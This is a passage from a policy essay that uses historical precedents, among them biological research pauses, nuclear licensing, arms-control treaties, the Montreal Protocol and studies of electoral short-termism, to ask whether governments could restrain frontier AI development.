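| Instrument | Voluntary halt, then funding conditions | Funding conditions | Professional norm, budget clause, criminal law | Licences and safety rules |
| How long | Months for the halt, about five years for the tightest rules | 38 months, then again since 2025 | Since 2015 in the United States | About 50 years |
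| What ended it | Evidence of safety | A new review process in 2017; the later restraint continues | Nothing so far | Demand for power is weakening it |

Four cases in which restraint succeeded in some way prove little about how often it succeeds, and Maas's unseen cases could raise or lower any estimate. But the four cases can show which circumstances made restraint easier.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

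Few people had to agree to these restraints. The scientists who mattered for recombinant DNA could fit into one conference centre, and the 2014 pause involved 14 institutions. Frontier AI is in a fairly similar position, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models and the heads of several already want some form of common pace. Restraint is harder for models slightly behind the frontier, because more companies can build them and some publish them for anyone to copy.

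In the three biological cases, profit was also distant or small. Gene splicing had no products in 1974, the ferret experiments produced nothing to sell, and embryo editing had hardly any customers. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, already have paying customers, and they capture a much larger share of the value they create than a vaccine maker could have captured from a faster trial.

Agreement among scientists mattered most where officials couldn't watch every laboratory. Biologists broadly agreed about recombinant DNA, first that it might be dangerous and later that it mostly wasn't, and the rules changed with their views. They have never agreed about gain-of-function research, and policy on it has repeatedly reversed. AI looks more like gain-of-function research. Amodei, Scher and colleagues, and Kapoor and colleagues all take AI's risks seriously, but they disagree about whether to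 pace it, halt it or concentrate on resilience. Korzekwa doubts that scientists could make AI taboo as they did geoengineering, because AI has a large body of research and many people whose careers depend on it.

Because the NIH funded biologists, the government could influence their research without a new law. It could set conditions on grants quickly, revise them, and punish a university by cutting off its funding. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so no American agency has comparable leverage over its developers. Government contracts give officials some influence, but a company can decline a contract and continue its work.

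Without that leverage, a government would need something closer to nuclear licensing. Nuclear power had private owners, paying customers and rich suppliers, and rules still slowed it for half a century. But a reactor is easy to recognise early in its construction, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. The danger from reactors also grows roughly with their number. Korzekwa warns that if one AI system could cause a global catastrophe, even restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

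Licensing also came earlier for nuclear power than it would for AI. American law has required a federal licence for commercial reactors since 1954, three years before the first large one began supplying electricity, so regulators never had to take away a freedom the industry already had. A licensing law for frontier AI would have to take such a freedom away from some of the most valuable companies in the world.

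## What happened when rival states agreed to limits

A government can cut off a laboratory's grant or refuse to license a reactor, but it has no such power over a rival state. An agreement between rivals tends to last only while each side would rather keep it than break it and can tell what the other is doing. Between 1963 and 1987, states signed four major treaties on dangerous technologies, with very different results.

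### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Fallout from nuclear tests was a politically unusual danger because it was already doing harm and anyone could be a victim. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In 1954, fallout from an American explosion about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one man's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how fear of fallout strengthened opposition to testing around the world, while the US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health.

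Negotiators first wanted to ban all nuclear tests. In 1958 a conference of experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three governments stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated. But an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some ambiguous tremors.

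The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how many visits inspectors could make each year to check for secret nuclear tests. In the early 1960s American officials usually proposed 20, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 tremors a year. The Soviet Union usually offered no more than three. If it had secretly held five tests in a year and inspectors had chosen tremors at random, 20 visits would have had a 68% chance of reaching at least one test, eight visits 35%, and three visits 14%. President Kennedy was willing to consider six visits, or even five, but the Soviet Union would not raise its offer. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

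The US Air Force made agreement harder by greatly overestimating the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which made policing a ban seem to require more inspection visits than it did. The work was so secret that nobody corrected the error for several years.

Khrushchev resumed testing in September 1961, and the Americans followed. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. After the Cuban missile crisis both sides wanted an agreement more, and in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because experts doubted they could detect cheating, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

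The treaty has held well among its members, although Physics Today's *Limited Test Ban Treaty signed* (2015) mentions one or two violations. France and China refused to sign. France held 50 more tests in the atmosphere, and China held its last in 1980. Both now keep to the treaty's terms, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The treaty did more to steer the superpowers' tests underground than to restrain them, and the superpowers went on developing weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit their arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, because underground tests are much more expensive.

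### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation that fits Khrushchev's refusal. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals would often both benefit from agreeing to build fewer. When such agreements fail, people usually blame the fear of cheating. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also learn where to aim missiles, whom to recruit as a spy or how weak the army is. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

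In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches, and an agreement has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that detection must be likely enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, cheating does not pay if:

(chance that the rival finds out) × (value of the agreement) ≥ (chance of success) × (gain from success) − (cost of trying)

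In an invented example, a year of secret work costs 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 30, for an expected profit of 2. If the rival discovers the work or sees the finished weapon, the cheating state loses an agreement worth 5. The rival has to find out at least 40% of the time to make cheating unprofitable. It sees every finished weapon, but only 10% of attempts produce one, so monitoring has to catch a third of the unsuccessful attempts. If the weapon is worth 50, that share rises to 78%.

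The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain by attacking or building up its own forces. Suppose it would gain once its inspectors could catch more than 60% of attempts to cheat. An agreement on the weapon worth 30 can work if inspectors can catch between 33% and 60% of attempts. No detection rate works for the weapon worth 50, because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would reveal too much to be safe.

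If inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, rival states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon. They also don't need inspectors if spies and satellites can gather enough information from outside.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards, but failed to limit military aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making them. After 1991 Iraq kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

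Well-designed inspections can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access in the United States, including to commercial factories. The 1987 treaty instead put a sensor at the gate of one Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a similar permitted one. The sensor could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's design.

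The theory fits the test ban well. Each side could detect most atmospheric tests from outside its rival's territory, so banning them required no inspectors. A ban on underground tests did require them, and the Soviet Union regarded inspection as espionage. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* gives good evidence that this objection was more than an excuse. The Soviet Union accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which covered a continent where it had few military secrets.

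But some American opponents of a complete test ban would have objected even if inspectors could detect all Soviet cheating. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, argued that the United States needed to test in every environment to achieve or keep superiority in nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that even people who want superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, but this assumes the Soviet Union would have agreed to remain inferior.

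### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but provides no inspectors to check that they comply. Cross (2021) reports that the American negotiator called it a "gentleman's agreement". A British draft had included verification and a ban on weapons research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to a presentation from CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

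The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks by mid-1971, so the convention did not require it to give up anything more. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its own programme. CISSM attributes this partly to scientists who wanted money for genetics research, and partly to the chance to gain an advantage once the Americans had stopped. Dozens of institutes and factories worked under civilian cover. At one of them, only 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the work was offensive.

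American intelligence agencies understood the programme poorly until the early 1980s. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected in October 1989 and described the programme to Western officials. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers lacked the conditions for an agreement that both would keep. Vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as makers of biological weapons, and satellite images can't show what is growing inside a building, so proving compliance would have required very intrusive inspections. Both sides could still sign because neither could check much of what the other had promised.

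Later attempts to add inspections met the same trade-off. British and American teams visited Soviet and then Russian sites from 1991 to 1994, and what they saw confirmed their suspicions even though their hosts lied. Russia then demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas and long negotiations over definitions before anyone could visit its military sites, and the visits stopped. States also spent years negotiating a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme that concludes that Washington passed up routine inspections in Russia mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

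According to CISSM, a state can cheat for 18 years if nobody verifies what it does. The visits in the 1990s suggest that inspections would have helped, but also that evidence of cheating is not enough to end it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that only a few members are known to have violated the convention, though nobody can be confident in that count without inspections. Members are still discussing verification. A working group has to make recommendations to a conference in 2027, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reported during the group's 2026 talks that only five days of negotiation remained.

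A broader ban is sometimes easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman note that between the wars the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, and inspectors would not have had to tell an army lorry from a farmer's. None of the powers wanted to give up that much. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe this as the general dilemma of dual-use technology, since states want to limit the military use without losing the civilian one. In biology, a ban broad enough to verify easily would probably also stop vaccine production.

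### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

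In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Writing in Verfassungsblog, Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, which implies that 22 to 29 did not end in a lasting arsenal. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons that the Soviet Union had left on their territory.

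India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq and Libya secretly worked on nuclear weapons while they were members.

Not every abandoned nuclear weapons programme ended because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some states stopped before it existed, and others had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them or found a bomb too expensive. Many members never wanted one. The treaty probably helped most with countries that were willing to go without nuclear weapons if their neighbours did, because inspections gave each of them some evidence about the others.

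Those inspections mostly follow the uranium and plutonium. Coe and Vaynman point out that the plants that make bomb material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without learning much about a country's army. Checking that nobody is turning the material into a bomb is harder, because the work is small and could take place on any of many military bases. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran likewise provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but little access to military sites. This focus makes inspections acceptable to more governments but leaves gaps. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States.

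The five nuclear powers have kept less of their side of the bargain. The United States and Russia made deep cuts to their arsenals after the Cold War, but none of the five has disarmed.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was about pollution, but it too depended on rivals agreeing to give up something useful. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Members at first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. As substitutes improved, they decided to phase these CFCs out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Chemical companies were among the most likely opponents, but they could sell the substitutes, which gave them a reason to accept the rules.

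Nearly every country took part in the Montreal Protocol. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of possible AI agreements, cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each country by itself. The protocol did this partly by restricting members' trade in CFCs with non-members. Suppose a country saves 4 by staying out but would lose 10 if every other country refused to trade with it. If members account for 30% of its trade, it loses 3 by staying out, so it doesn't join. At 50% it would lose 5, so it joins, which raises the loss for countries still outside. A treaty like this can spread rapidly once enough large economies have joined.

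Trade restrictions alone would have hit poorer countries hard, so members gave them ten extra years to comply and in 1990 agreed to create a fund to cover their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Scientists could check compliance without inspecting factories, because CFCs mix into the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

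Secretly producing CFCs earns some money and thins the ozone layer slightly, but it does not give a country power over its neighbours. Other countries could therefore wait several years for proof of cheating without putting themselves in danger. Few military agreements let countries wait that long safely. Frontier AI also has no safer substitute that does the same work, as CFCs did.

### Ratification, withdrawal and votes

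American treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. Kennedy feared that opposition from the Joint Chiefs would defeat the test ban, and he won their approval by accepting conditions about continued testing and better monitoring. He also campaigned for public support and, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, won over a fearful public and a divided Senate within two months. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

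So the need for ratification helped keep underground testing going, but it also gave the armed forces a reason to accept the treaty. A complete ban was less successful, even after detection improved. States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and Burr and Montford report that by 2003 monitors could detect explosions above one kiloton in any environment with high probability. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, and George W. Bush campaigned for president against it, arguing that nobody could verify or enforce it.

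Agreements can win votes, though clear cases are scarce. Adlai Stevenson called for a nuclear test ban in his 1956 presidential campaign and lost. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's campaign attacked Barry Goldwater for voting against the test ban, with an advertisement about radioactive fallout in children's food, and Johnson won easily. Richard Nixon signed the Biological Weapons Convention and an arms agreement with the Soviet Union in the spring of 1972, then won 49 states that November. Both presidents had other advantages, so these elections don't show how many votes the agreements won. But they suggest that a leader can campaign on restraint when voters already fear the danger.

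For the United States, leaving a treaty is easier than joining one, because presidents have withdrawn from several without a Senate vote. The United States rejected a protocol for verifying the ban on biological weapons six months after George W. Bush took office. Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in 2020. A rival that expects the United States to withdraw has less reason to make permanent concessions.

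Elections are only part of the problem. Trump's government said it was leaving the missile treaty because Russia had violated it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia had had no change of leader when it did so. The Soviet government broke the biological convention without facing a competitive election.

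Some analysts worry more that democracies hold on to bad agreements too long. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the arms control process. The record is mixed. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested to Moscow six or seven times about a 1979 anthrax accident in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological institute, according to CISSM. But in 1990, when the United States and Britain had Pasechnik's evidence, they told Moscow they wanted to settle the matter privately. The United States also stayed in the missile treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of breaking it.

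A new leader can also make agreement possible. After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and disorganisation, and they accepted inspections for the missile treaty. In a 2026 book summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

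### Which features went with compliance

| | Could others detect cheating? | What members gave up | Extra incentives | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Usually, from outside | Some ways of testing | Few | Good among members; France and China stayed out |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Often, with inspectors | The option of a bomb, for most members | Nuclear technology and the threat of sanctions | Mostly good, with serious violations |
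| Biological convention | Rarely | A whole class of weapons | Few | A huge Soviet violation; otherwise uncertain |
| Montreal Protocol | Usually, by sampling the air | Chemicals that had substitutes | Trade restrictions and payments | Very good |

Compliance was best where others could detect cheating without learning military secrets, and where members could get most of what they wanted another way. For example, the nuclear powers could still test underground, and refrigerator makers could buy other coolants. Rewards and penalties seem to have helped the Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the test ban held with little of either. The biological convention started as a total ban, but that alone does not explain its weaker compliance, since the Montreal Protocol became one too.

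Four treaties are too few to establish a general rule. The helpful features often appeared together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. States also tend to sign the agreements they expect to keep, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. Violations are hard to detect without inspections, so the record of an uninspected treaty may be worse than it appears.

The biological convention is probably the closest precedent for technologies that combine AI and biology, because much of the work is small in scale, has civilian uses and is hard to see from outside. Large AI data centres are easier to find, but an inspector would also have to learn what the chips were being used for, possibly without seeing commercial or military secrets.

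## Whether elections make governments short-sighted

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus described a political business cycle. A government stimulates the economy before an election, which cuts unemployment, and after winning it imposes austerity to bring down the inflation that follows. This works only if voters have short memories. Nordhaus looked for the cycle in the unemployment figures of nine democracies and found a marked cycle in three of them.

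People often cite this theory to explain why governments neglect distant problems. Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, reviews 57 studies of the subject and considers that explanation incomplete. Nordhaus's theory describes politicians who bring benefits forward, but a government that slows a dangerous technology has to impose a burden now for a later benefit.

### Why a leader might pass over a good measure

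Suppose a government can spend 1 now to prevent harm in ten years that is worth 6 in today's money. The leader faces elections in two and six years, and must win both to be in office when the benefit arrives. If the chance of winning is 60% each time, the chance of winning both is 36%.

Suppose also that the leader cares only about popularity and loses 1 unit of it now by adopting the measure. If voters eventually give full credit for the benefit, the leader's expected gain is 0.36 × 6, or 2.16, so the measure is still worth adopting. If they give only a third of the credit for preventing a disaster, the expected gain is 0.72 and the leader rejects the measure, even though its benefit is six times its cost.

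| Chance of winning each election | Gain with full credit | Gain with a third of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.16 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 4.86 | 1.62 |

In this example, the leader rejects the measure only when their hold on office is insecure and voters give little credit for prevention, so the election date alone isn't enough to stop it. Real leaders may also care about the result for its own sake, or about their party's reputation after they leave. On the other hand, the example ignores that an unpopular measure can reduce the chance of winning the next election.

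### What American voters reward

The best-known evidence on whether voters reward prevention comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending in American counties to presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings in the vote.

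Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. The estimates for preparedness are precise enough to rule out a gain even a fifth as large as the one from the same percentage increase in relief.

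Yet each dollar spent on preparedness reduced disaster damage by about $7 over the next four-year election cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15, counting later cycles and allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. The statistical margin is wide, from about $3 to $27, but even the low end is a good return. The $15 figure is also an average for projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project would probably save less.

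The data don't fit well with the explanation that voters care only about the recent past, because relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over the previous three years. Confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the reason either, since voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief that paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending goes to shared needs, so nobody can tell from these figures whether voters would reward prevention given directly to individuals. If they would, a government could make some protective measures more popular by providing them this way, for instance by giving households air filters instead of improving ventilation in public buildings.

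Voters may also reward prevention more when they can see it. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in the counties of these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. They also mention airport security, a highly visible form of prevention on which governments spent heavily, and perhaps too much, after the attacks of September 2001.

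An effect of zero also means that preparing for disasters didn't lose votes. That is encouraging for vaccine stockpiles and outbreak detection, but it is little evidence of how voters would react to a pause in AI training or a ban on some kind of experiment.

### How long gratitude lasts

German voters remember for longer than Nordhaus's theory assumes, but not much longer. In August 2002, weeks before a national election, the river Elbe flooded large parts of eastern Germany, and Gerhard Schröder's government responded with generous aid. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller compared flooded districts with others and estimated that the response gained Schröder's party 7 percentage points in the affected areas that September. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none by 2009.

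A party that acts early in its term may therefore still get some credit from voters at the next election. But most of the reward disappeared within three years, even though this was close to the best case for gratitude, with a visible disaster, fast help and money that went to identifiable people. A measure whose benefit takes ten years to arrive faces a more serious problem, because voters have nothing to be grateful for until then, by which time another party may be in office.

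### Whether voters are the obstacle

Voters who don't reward prevention may still be willing to pay for it. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median allocation to preparedness was 48%. Between 1985 and 2010, by contrast, federal agencies spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness.

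This suggests that the public would accept far more prevention than it gets. But respondents could favor prevention without paying higher taxes, and people with no strong opinion often divide a sum roughly evenly when asked to split it in two.

Information and price both changed people's answers in the survey, but not by much. A randomly chosen group read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They put about $5 million more into preparedness than people who hadn't read this. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. In a separate question about a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, cutting the price from $14 million to $2 million raised support by less than 5 points on a 100-point scale.

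People who had lived through disasters seemed no keener on preparedness than others, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured experience by people's own reports or by records of damage in their counties. More patient people wanted to spend more on prevention, but only by about 2 percentage points of the budget. If the finding about experience carries over to technology, a government can't assume that people who have suffered from a cyberattack will support defences against the next one.

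Voters may instead value future benefits but doubt that politicians will deliver them. Ogami describes an American experiment on pension reform by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews in which distrust of government and uncertainty about complicated policies reduced support more than impatience did. In later work, Jacobs and Matthews found that people were more willing to pay higher taxes for infrastructure when the rules made it hard to divert the money.

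Whether voters are impatient or distrustful matters because the remedies differ. Impatient voters want the benefit sooner, while distrustful voters might accept a long wait if someone other than the current minister controlled the money, or if a rule made it hard to change course.

Other experiments complicate this account. Most people in a British survey gave future generations at least as much weight as their own, but most people in a German one wanted their government to put present needs first. Finns accepted policies whose benefits would arrive in 5 to 10 years, but their support dropped sharply when the wait was 20 to 30 years. Those who trusted politicians were no more patient. In several European countries, support for spending on education and childcare fell considerably when the money had to come from pensions or unemployment benefits.

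These studies suggest that voters seldom oppose long-term policy in principle, but that their support is shallow and easily lost to a competing demand. When the benefit is less than a decade away, distrust probably explains more of their reluctance than impatience does. Amodei and others expect serious danger from AI much sooner than that, so on this evidence impatience should be a smaller obstacle to AI policy than to climate policy, provided that voters believe the forecast.

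### What politicians believe about voters

Politicians act on what they think voters want, and they may misjudge it. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) surveyed more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada between 2020 and 2022. Each had to decide what to do about a failing bridge. A quick repair would last 10 years. A new bridge would last at least 60, but building it would disrupt traffic for five years.

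Each year, most politicians chose the new bridge. In 2021 the researchers rewrote the question to stress longer commutes and frustrated residents, and support fell by about 12 percentage points. Politicians who answered both versions changed their minds at nearly the same rate, so a different mix of people didn't cause the drop. But the new wording also shortened the repair from four months to ten weeks, which made it more attractive, so the extra disruption may not account for the whole change.

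The survey also asked the politicians whether voters focus on the short or long term. About 48% leaned towards saying short and 35% towards saying long. Those who thought voters were short-sighted were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge, a bigger difference than the rewritten question made. Perhaps they hold back because they expect voters to punish them, or perhaps people who think ahead assume that everyone else does too, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

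How soon a politician faced re-election made no detectable difference. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which politicians get more short-sighted as the vote approaches. Sheffer and colleagues offer several reasons for caution. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so an approaching vote may not worry them. The effect might appear only in the last few weeks before a vote, or only on subjects such as taxes. The bridge was also hypothetical, so the politicians risked no complaints from real motorists.

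Research on national governments is also mixed. Ogami reports that democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, and that ruling parties in 125 countries tended to produce fewer environmental rules in the year before a legislative election. But election years had no significant effect on carbon emissions in rich countries. In the US House of Representatives, members of both parties were more likely to support environmental bills shortly before an election. These included members who received large donations from the oil and gas industry, who tended to oppose such bills at other times.

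That last finding suggests that an election can weaken a lobby. A legislator can safely please a donor when few people are watching, but as an election approaches, supporting a popular long-term measure may be safer. The effect of elections on restraint then depends on whether voters already want it.

### What longer terms change

If elections make politicians short-sighted, less frequent elections should make them less so. Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025) tested this in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length* by studying 21 American states that lengthened their governors' terms from two years to four at different times between 1937 and 2008. They compared each state's finances before and after the change with those of states that still had two-year terms.

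Longer terms for governors reduced state spending by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 7.4% of the state's economy. Spending did not change this way in states where voters had rejected a longer term, which makes it more likely that the reform caused the drop. Candidates for governor were also better educated after the terms lengthened.

Cipullo and colleagues conclude that governors became more far-sighted, because day-to-day spending fell significantly while investment in things like roads did not. Their main figures don't support this very well. Day-to-day spending fell from about 5.7% of the economy to 5.4%, and investment fell from about 1.6% to 1.5%, a similar proportional cut. The fall in investment is too small to distinguish from chance, but that doesn't show that governors protected investment. Investment rose slightly under an alternative statistical method, so the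 question remains open.

Governors also kept raising spending for elections. In election years they spent nearly as much under four-year terms as under two-year terms, and most of the saving came in the years between. Longer terms thus made the spending cycle less frequent but didn't end it. Four-year terms would also make little difference to a measure whose benefits take ten years to appear, since they end long before then.

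### When governments do invest in the future

Governments in competitive democracies still sometimes impose losses now for distant benefits. In his 2011 book *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs examined pension reforms in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States and identified three conditions for it:

1. **Electoral safety.** The government can lose some votes without losing office.
2. **Expected returns.** Its leaders believe that the policy will work and that the benefit will be large.
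3. **Institutional capacity.** It can get the policy past the groups that would pay for it.

Canada met all three in 1997. The national pension plan was heading for a shortfall, so the federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from 5.6% of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9% by 2003. The governing Liberals faced a divided opposition and won an election that June. Actuaries had made the shortfall hard to dispute, and the provinces shared responsibility for the plan, so no single government would take all the blame.

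There is fairly good evidence that electoral safety helps governments act for the long term, but there are exceptions. Ogami cites research in which less competitive elections were associated with higher petrol taxes and more investment in climate policy. Yet House Republicans who had won narrowly were more likely to vote for environmental bills at election time. Electoral safety probably helps long-term policies when they are unpopular but hurts them when voters want them.

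Jacobs found that an interest group is more likely to accept a painful reform when it can't shift the burden to someone else. An employers' association that can make workers pay for a pension deficit will try to. If the unions are strong enough to stop that, both sides have a reason to fix the deficit. Other studies in Ogami's review also find more long-term investment where employers and unions take part in making policy, partly because they can bargain over compensation. Germany, for example, got agreement to end coal power by 2038 through a commission that promised large payments to the affected regions and companies.

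Economic conditions also affect how far ahead governments plan. Governments that reduce spending tend to cut infrastructure and research more than education and childcare, perhaps because families notice a lost nursery place at once. Foresight can vary even within one political system. *Context Matters*, an article in the *Journal of Common Market Studies*, reports that the short-sightedness of European Union climate policy has differed over time and between policy areas.

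By these standards, American restraint on AI currently lacks expected returns more clearly than it lacks electoral safety. The Constitution bars President Trump from a third term, so his own re-election can't explain his refusal to slow AI, although his party's prospects might. Since he thinks the worst warnings are exaggerated, he would probably make the same choice with a ten-year term.

### Devices for holding a government to its course

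Even a leader who wants to act may hesitate if the next government can undo everything. Swedish local politicians saw less conflict between long-term investment and winning votes when they thought their successors were unlikely to reverse the policy. Governments have tried several ways to make reversal harder.

**Independent agencies** have their strongest record in central banking, where they prevent politicians from cutting interest rates before an election, as Nordhaus worried they would. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Public opinion may explain part of this, because countries whose voters hate inflation are more likely to create independent central banks. But when Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, the inflation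 expectations implied by bond prices fell immediately, which suggests that independence itself made a difference.

Inflation is an easy target to check because statisticians publish a figure every month. An independent AI regulator would have no comparable target, as the argument over Pachocki's proposed limit shows. It would therefore need wide discretion, and voters have more reason to object to unelected officials who make contested judgements than to those who pursue a number set by Parliament.

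**Targets in law** have a mixed record. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 introduced legally binding limits on emissions for successive five-year periods, and an expert committee to advise on them and report on progress. Britain met the first three limits, which ran to 2022, but the recession after 2008 and the decline of coal caused much of the fall in emissions, so the law's effect is hard to measure. The law did let campaigners challenge the government in court. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting later limits were inadequate, and ministers had to rewrite them.

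A 2015 British law setting foreign aid at 0.7% of national income was much weaker. In 2021 the government cut aid to 0.5% without repealing the law, which required only that a minister explain the shortfall to Parliament. Legal limits can also lead governments to fund spending in other ways. Nearly every American state has to balance its budget, but Cipullo and colleagues found that governors on two-year terms paid for much of their extra spending with federal grants.

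An announced ban can work as a target if companies believe it. In 2017 France said it would end sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040, which gave carmakers a reason to invest in electric ones. Carmakers that have invested have less reason to oppose the ban.

**Automatic triggers** make a policy take effect unless politicians vote to stop it. In 1997 the US Congress adopted a formula that would cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, if spending grew too fast. One cut took effect, in 2002. Congress then overrode the formula 17 times and abolished it in 2015.

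A similar device worked much better for closing military bases. For about a decade Congress had blocked nearly every major closure, because each base had a local representative to defend it. From 1988 an independent commission drew up a single list of closures for each round, which took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Five rounds closed more than 350 installations. Members could vote against the list to please their districts, knowing it would take effect anyway. But Congress must authorise each new round, and it has refused to do so since 2005.

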